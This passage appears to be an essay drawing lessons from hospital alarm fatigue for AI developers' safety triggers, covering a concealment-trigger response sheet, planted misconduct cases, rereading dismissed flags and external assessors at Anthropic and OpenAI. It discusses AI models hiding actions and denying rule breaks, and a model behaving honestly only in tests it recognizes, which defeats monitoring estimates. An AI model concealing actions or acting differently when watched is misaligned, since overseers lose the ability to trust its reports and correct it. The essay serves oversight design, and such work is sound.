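The Cleveland Clinic monitors its patients from a separate site, where technicians can call the emergency team directly. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* reports that the site gave accurate early notice in 79% of emergency team activations, though about 42% of its notifications concerned problems such as failed electrodes. Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016) reports that the hospital monitored fewer patients under this system without an increase in cardiac or respiratory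 arrests. These results don't show that the notices saved lives. A direct line to the emergency team would, however, have given the technician in the 2019 case someone else to call.

### An evaluation in four hospitals

*Perceptually Discriminating the Highest Priority Alarms Reduces Response Time* (Hansen, Patterson and colleagues, 2021) measured the effects of redesigning the alarms on nurses' phones at four hospitals. Emergency alarms, which a clinician triggers after finding a patient in danger, used to sound much like the rest. The redesign gave them a distinctive tone and a recorded voice naming the emergency, according to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2021). The hospitals also delayed some automatic alarms by 20 seconds so that a nurse already in the room could deal with them first.

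The researchers compared the 15 months before the change with the 25 months after it. The average response time to emergency alarms fell from 127 seconds to 52 at the cardiac hospital, from 27 to 22 at the main hospital, and from 18 to 15 at the cancer hospital. The number of automatic alarms fell by 25%. But nurses took longer to respond to three kinds of automatic cardiac alarm at all four hospitals.

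Part of that slowdown may come from the 20-second delay, depending on when timing began. Nurses may also have inferred that an alarm without a voice could wait. Because the hospitals changed the sounds and the number of alarms together, the study can't separate their effects. Hansen and colleagues credit the distinct sound, while Patterson, in the university's summary, suggests that fewer alarms helped nurses pick out the emergencies. A developer that creates a new top grade for flags should also measure responses to the grade just below it.

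### A response sheet for the concealment trigger

The sheet below applies these lessons to the invented concealment trigger. The trigger counts only concealment serious enough to need a fix, and one grave case fires it. With the cases in the worked audit, it would have fired two to four times in six months.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fires when | Within 30 days, reviewers confirm three hidden actions that needed a fix, or one in which the model broke an explicit rule and denied it |
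| Recipient | The safety officer on duty, by name; the deputy after 15 minutes without an acknowledgment; the head of safety after 30 |
| Automatic first step | The access system immediately withdraws the model's permission to change training data |
| First check | Compare the model's reports with the file-change log; rule out a faulty test and duplicate cases |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the firing |
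| Full response | The head of infrastructure also withdraws permission to change code |
| If nobody decides in time | The access system carries out the full response |
| Who may dismiss | The head of safety and a senior reviewer from a team that does not use the model, both signing, and only if the condition was not met |
| Who may restore access after the full response | The head of safety, after signing an account of the cause and of what has changed |
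| Written disposition | Evidence, decision, reasons, names, any dissent, and the date of the next check |

The line about dismissal separates the factual question of whether three cases occurred from the question of whether the response is worth its drawbacks. People under pressure tend to confuse the two. The company already decided the second question when it adopted the trigger, so "we need this model for Monday's release" is not a reason for dismissal. If the signers can't tell whether a case was real, they have not shown that the condition was unmet, and the response goes ahead.

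Suppose reviewers confirm a third case at 4:10 on a Friday afternoon. The officer on duty acknowledges the page eight minutes later, by which time the model can no longer change training data. On Saturday morning the two signers record this disposition:

> Case 2 is an artifact because the test's log left out a message in which the model reported the change. Cases 1 and 3 are real, but two cases are not enough to meet the condition. We restored access to training data at 11:20. The head of engineering wanted it restored on Friday evening. The test's owner will repair the log, and we will rerun the test on Tuesday.

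If neither signer had been reachable, the full response would have taken effect at 4:10 on Saturday afternoon. The default has to be the cautious action, because otherwise anyone who wanted to avoid the response could let the deadline pass. The sheet is an inference from hospital practice, and no developer has tested it.

### Why dismissal needs a second person

The person harmed by a delay often knows the most about the evidence. The team that runs a test may be the first to notice that its log is incomplete, so excluding that team would lead to mistakes. But commercial pressure can distort the team's judgment, so the team should not be able to dismiss a triggered alert on its own.

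Suppose a product manager would wrongly dismiss 30% of a trigger's real alarms, and a reviewer with no stake in the release would wrongly dismiss 10%. If both must agree to dismiss an alarm, and their errors are independent, they will wrongly dismiss only 3%. But if each alone would dismiss 90% of false alarms, together they will dismiss only 81%, so the share of false alarms that lead to a needless response rises from 10% to 19%. This increase is acceptable when the response is easy to reverse. Requiring agreement helps less if the reviewer's career depends on the manager, because their errors will then tend to coincide.

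Another of the Joint Commission's goals requires hospital leaders to define in writing the conflicts of interest that could affect safety and quality of care, and to write a policy for addressing them. For each trigger, an AI developer could similarly list in advance the people whose bonuses or deadlines depend on the model staying in service.

Raising a trigger's threshold should be more tightly controlled than dismissing a single firing, which affects one case and leaves a record. A higher threshold prevents future firings, so there are no decisions about them to review. The company should not change a threshold while a firing is unresolved. Before making a change, it should run the proposed threshold on past records and list the firings that would disappear. Whoever approves the change should have no stake in the model's release.

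Controlling settings too tightly also does harm. At UCSF, one patient set off thousands of needless alarms because nobody adjusted the heart-rate limit. The officer on duty at an AI company should therefore be able to mute a single broken test without asking anyone, as long as the mute appears in the log and expires automatically after, say, 72 hours.

### One costly response or a small first step

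If a trigger's only response is to take a model out of service, the reviewer looking at the third case knows that confirming it will stop colleagues' work, and she may start looking for reasons to call it harmless. A mandatory first step that causes little disruption reduces that pressure and gives every firing a visible consequence. Easy checks kept people from ignoring alarms in the laboratory, and a small first step may similarly keep executives from ignoring triggers, though nobody has tested this.

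The small step risks becoming a formality. If the access system withdraws a permission every month and someone restores it the next morning without reading the cases, staff will learn to treat the trigger as a minor inconvenience. Under the sheet above, the small step therefore becomes the full response after 24 hours unless two people sign a reason for stopping it.

OpenAI already has an automatic step of this kind. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place without internet access and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Fatigue and deadline pressure don't affect an automatic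 stop, but a person still has to decide when work resumes.

Anthropic has also considered graded responses. It writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, below its threshold for automated research. The policy does not yet include them.

### Who decides under current frameworks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on other companies' models posing the same risks anyway.

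The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes each new version, with a list of changes, by the date it takes effect. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the officer, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. So the chief executive, who has a lot to lose from a delay, shares the ordinary decisions with one subordinate or colleague but needs the board's approval to change the rules.

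OpenAI's framework assigns oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to AiNews. The stability of the supporting staff is less clear. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains. A response sheet that names a team should also name who takes over its duties after a reorganization.

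OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework made the triggers clearer but their consequences less certain. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company reduced its capability levels to two, High and Critical, each tied to specific commitments. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. But Fortune (2025) reported that the company also said it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier rule had been to release nothing above "medium risk".

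Experts were divided. Some praised OpenAI for publishing the update and noted improvements. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment in models used inside the company. But he objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards.

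Anthropic gave the fullest defense of taking rivals into account when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument has some force, since a rival's dangerous model threatens the public whatever a careful company does. But it also gives a company under commercial pressure a new reason to dismiss a trigger that has fired, and outsiders may be unable to check whether the rival's model is really comparable. Anthropic sensibly requires its board and trust to approve decisions based largely on this argument, and OpenAI could adopt a similar rule in the next version of its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face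 breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after a model came close to its critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its controls at the same time, so the rewrite doesn't look like an attempt to avoid the threshold.

A much smaller revision is harder to judge. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the extra days had produced better tests and that it wanted to avoid rushed ones. Being three days late is weak evidence for adding three months, though the decision may well be right. If the company had needed approval from someone with no interest in a longer interval, that person might have asked why four months would not be enough.

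## Checking that fewer alarms have not meant missed events

After a developer makes a trigger fire less often, a month with few firings can mean that the change removed needless ones, or that the trigger no longer detects misconduct. Hospitals have the same problem after reducing alarms, and their attempts to rule out missed events show how hard that is.

### An alarm limit of zero

ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* ranks dangerously low default alarm limits on anesthesia machines sixth. These limits apply when a new operation starts. According to TechNation, hospitals can configure some machines so that a lower limit defaults to zero or another unsafe value. ECRI has investigated many incidents in which such defaults let dangerous conditions go undetected, and some patients suffered brain damage or died.

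ECRI (2021) gave an example after testing two machines made by Mindray. The alarm for low minute volume, the amount of gas a patient breathes in a minute, sounds when the reading falls below a limit. A limit of zero switches the alarm off, because no reading can fall below zero. A patient could then stop breathing for long enough to die from lack of oxygen without setting it off. ECRI had seen the problem repeatedly in the machines it tested, and had investigated several deaths that a reasonable default would probably have prevented.

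Anesthesia staff often set this limit to zero temporarily, such as when a heart-lung machine takes over a patient's breathing. But if zero is the default, the next operation also starts without the alarm, and the person in charge may assume it works. Mindray changed its software so that the default can't go below 0.1 liters a minute, though staff can still choose zero during an operation. A resting adult breathes roughly six liters a minute, so an alarm set at the new minimum would catch little except a near-total stop in breathing.

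Tissot explains in *Why Do New Defaults Turn Off CO2 and Apnea Alarms?* that a hospital can set one of GE Healthcare's alarms for stopped breathing to be off by default during manual ventilation. When the user switches to manual, the machine still shows a confirmation prompt before turning the alarm off. This makes the choice visible, but someone who sees the same prompt in every operation may start to click "Yes" without reading it, as users of Claude Code seem to do with permission prompts.

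An AI developer could follow Mindray by letting staff mute a monitor during a training run but turning it back on for every new run. It could also insert one session of known misconduct at the start of each run and pause the run until the right person receives the resulting page. Both ideas are inferences from the anesthesia case.

### How hospitals checked for harm

New delays and conditions cut alarms at Stanford by at least three-quarters. Yang and colleagues compared three four-week periods there, each with about 2,000 monitored patient-days, and found no increase in rapid response calls (which bring a team to a patient who is getting worse), emergency transfers or resuscitations.

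That is reassuring, but four weeks is a short time to look for rare events. To use invented figures, if the new settings doubled the true rate of arrests from two every four weeks to four, there would still be about a 27% chance of seeing no more arrests in the four weeks after the change than in the four weeks before.

Rapid response calls are also an ambiguous measure of safety, because an alarm is often the reason someone makes the call. If the new settings hid early signs of trouble, calls might fall. Arrests are much harder to overlook, but by the time one happens, the earlier warning has failed.

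Another method is to test the new limits on past emergencies. Researchers did this with heart and breathing rate limits based on data from hospitalized children. The new limits put 55.6% fewer readings out of range. Of 148 children who had a rapid response call or an arrest, 144 had an out-of-range reading beforehand under the old limits and 138 under the new ones. The pediatric hospitalist Galloway concluded that the new limits would not have missed any of these events, because other signs, such as difficulty breathing, revealed them. However, someone has to be looking at the child to notice some of those signs, and a monitor is most important when nobody is looking. This method also includes only the emergencies that somebody eventually noticed.

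The randomized trial in Philadelphia followed individual patients. Every week, the researchers searched the hospital's emergency records for children whose alarms staff had discussed at the safety meetings, and they read the charts of any who had needed emergency help before going home. They found no arrests and 26 rapid response calls, and judged that the changes in monitoring had caused none of the calls. The researchers were judging their own trial. They also reported no matching count for the comparison units, so it is hard to say whether 26 was high.

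### What "no events" can rule out

The worked audit's limit of 3/*n* for a sample with no cases in it applies here too, and it comes from a short calculation. If each trial has the same chance *p* of an event, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing none is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

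(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With one event instead of none, the upper limit is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*.

Staff in Philadelphia held 580 discussions and no arrests followed, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 190 discussions. Many of the discussions also led to no change to the monitor, so they can't show whether changing it is safe.

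| What counts as a trial | Number | Highest arrest rate consistent with none |
|---|---|---|
| Every discussion | 580 | 1 in 190 |
| Discussions that led to a change at the bedside | 346 | 1 in 115 |
| Discussions in which staff agreed to stop monitoring | about 116 | 1 in 39 |

The true limits are probably somewhat higher, because staff discussed some children more than once and those discussions were not independent.

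At the trial's pace, the four units holding the meetings would have about 1,240 discussions a year, so a rate of one arrest per 190 discussions would mean six or seven arrests a year. The hospital would probably have noticed that many on four ordinary wards, which is a better argument for safety than the trial's own count. According to *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, more than 90% of children's cardiac arrests in hospital happen in intensive care. We should therefore expect very few arrests in a ward study, and quite likely none even if a change had doubled the risk.

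### Whether fewer alarms helped patients

Most of these projects showed a drop in alarms, but few showed that patients were better off. Stanford's nurses felt better able to respond, but that is weaker evidence than measured response times. The four-hospital study of redesigned phone alarms measured response times, but its results were mixed and don't isolate the effect of having fewer alarms.

Better outcomes can be measured where emergencies are common. *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* cites work by Dewan and colleagues in which resuscitations fell 52% after a project that included twice-daily safety meetings and warning signs at the bedside. That project combined several time-consuming measures, so it is not evidence that cutting alarms saves lives.

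An AI developer that halves its flags can likewise say that reviewers have less to read, but it has to measure how much misconduct they catch before claiming they catch more.

### Planting known cases

Researchers in an American emergency department tested its heart monitoring by staging unannounced three-minute simulations of a slow heartbeat and of ventricular tachycardia while the usual staff were working. They then redesigned the system to make it easier to use and more relevant to staff. Detection rose from 5% to 55%, according to *Interdisciplinary in situ simulation-based medical education in the emergency department*. Counting alarms could not have revealed how many episodes staff were missing.

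To do the same, an AI developer would insert recorded sessions containing known misconduct into the traffic that its monitors inspect, and count how many led to a recorded decision by someone with authority to act. Giving planted cases directly to reviewers tests only the reviewers. A case can be lost before it reaches them, if the monitor does not flag it or an automated filter discards it. It can also be lost afterwards, if a reviewer confirms it but the page goes to someone who has left the company. The access system needs a list of the planted cases so that it doesn't withdraw a real model's permissions because of them, but the reviewers must not see the list.

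Suppose a developer has moved 1,400 of the concealment trigger's trivial flags a month to a silent log, leaving 600 for reviewers. Over the next three months, testers plant 300 sessions in which a model hides something serious, and all 300 lead to a decision. By the 3/*n* rule, the system could still be missing up to 1% of such cases. With one miss, the upper limit would be about 1.6%. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted cases without a miss.

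Planting a hundred cases a month would also raise the share of flags that deserve attention from one in 150 to about one in seven (104 of 700). People in the laboratory answered more alarms when more of them were true, so reviewers may read more carefully while the test is running. A result from one intensive quarter may therefore not hold for the next, which is a reason to plant cases permanently, at a rate the company can sustain.

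### Why planted cases may be too easy

The 1% applies only to real cases that resemble the planted ones. Testers can only write the kinds of concealment they can imagine, and they are likely to copy past incidents that the monitor already catches. They may write a session with one obvious lie, when a real session might spread a half-truth over six hours of ordinary work. Planted cases can also share accidental clues, such as the same test account or an unusually short log.

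Testers can make the planted cases more realistic by taking real sessions and changing only the action the model hides and its report of that action. Some of the testers should not know how the monitor works. After the test, the developer can ask reviewers to guess which cases were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the real miss rate is probably higher than the measured rate.

### Rereading dismissed flags

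Real cases that reviewers wrongly closed better show what the planted cases leave out. In the same three months, reviewers received 1,800 ordinary flags, confirmed 12 as real and dismissed 1,788. An independent team rereads 200 randomly chosen dismissals without seeing the original verdicts. Some confirmed cases are mixed in so that the team does not expect every case to be harmless. The team finds one serious concealment among the 200 dismissals.

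At a rate of one in 200, about nine of the 1,788 dismissals would be wrong, though the true number could be anywhere from one to about 42. If it is nine, reviewers missed nine of 21 real cases even though they caught all 300 planted ones. The developer should examine how the missed case differed from the planted ones, write new planted cases like it, and reread more dismissals.

Rereading dismissed flags can't uncover misconduct that the monitor never flagged. To find that, the developer also needs to log near misses, such as a session that scored 0.78 when the monitor flags anything above 0.80, and have people read a sample. The developer should also look for months that fall just short of firing the trigger. Suppose the trigger fires at three confirmed cases in a month, and reviewers confirm 20 cases in a year, with exactly two in each of nine months and never more than two. If cases arrived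 at random at that average rate, about three months would have exactly two cases, and about three would have three or more. The chance of no month reaching three would be only about 4%, so someone should check whether reviewers become stricter after the second case.

The developer can also track several measures of how reviewers work, none of which is enough by itself.

| Measure | Possible sign of fatigue | Other explanation to check |
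|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision for the slowest tenth of flags | It grows while the number of flags stays the same | Cases have become more complicated |
| Reading time per flag | It falls, and reviewers miss more planted cases | Testers have made the planted cases harder |
| Share of flags dismissed | It rises, and rereading finds more mistakes | The monitor has started flagging a new kind of case |

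The slowest tenth of responses is worth watching separately because a median can hide long delays, as it did on the ward in the first Philadelphia video study.

### When a model recognizes the test

When developers use a recorded session to test the monitor and the reviewers, the model's behavior is already fixed. But developers also stage situations to see whether a live model will misbehave, and then the result depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, worked on this problem with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the joint work showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior.

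Suppose a model hides an action in 2% of ordinary sessions, but recognizes 90% of staged ones and is always honest in those. It will then hide an action in only 0.2% of staged sessions. If the developer stages 300, there is a 55% chance of seeing no concealment. The 3/*n* rule would then give an upper limit of 1%, half the true rate. Staging more sessions would not fix this, because the rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

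Records of ordinary use are therefore better evidence, though they contain fewer serious cases. If a model misbehaves more often in ordinary use than in matching staged sessions, the developer should stop treating clean test results as a reason to relax a trigger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness that they are being evaluated among the limits of testing only a finished model. The organization argues that outsiders need the same access as an employee throughout development.

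### Who outside the company can check

A company that has just reduced the number of flags has an interest in finding that it missed nothing, so an outsider should run at least some of these checks. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

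The terms differ considerably. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) report METR's terms at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) gives Transluce's.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
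|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk team, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but it can require redactions in preset categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behavior | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
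| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

All three can tell the public something about how the restrictions affected their work. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a report mentions no missed cases because none were found or because they had to be left out.

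METR's assessment at OpenAI comes closest to the checks described here. In the plan Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed scope and will have the run's monitoring records, so it could in principle reread a random sample of the flags that OpenAI dismissed.

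METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic show why an outside opinion is useful even when nothing has gone badly wrong. 春夏冬 reports that in October METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. METR also doubted that the methods in Anthropic's report would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review, but it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk had been low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

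Critics say OpenAI's program gives assessors much less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

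The restriction on conversations matters particularly for alarm fatigue. A reviewer who has stopped reading flags closely might admit it to an outsider in conversation, but probably not in a statement that her employer must formally confirm. Planting cases and rereading dismissed flags can reveal the lapse without her admission. The results are a few counts that expose no trade secrets, so companies should have little reason to redact them. For models used only inside OpenAI, though, Transluce could not publish even those counts. It can report them only to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings.
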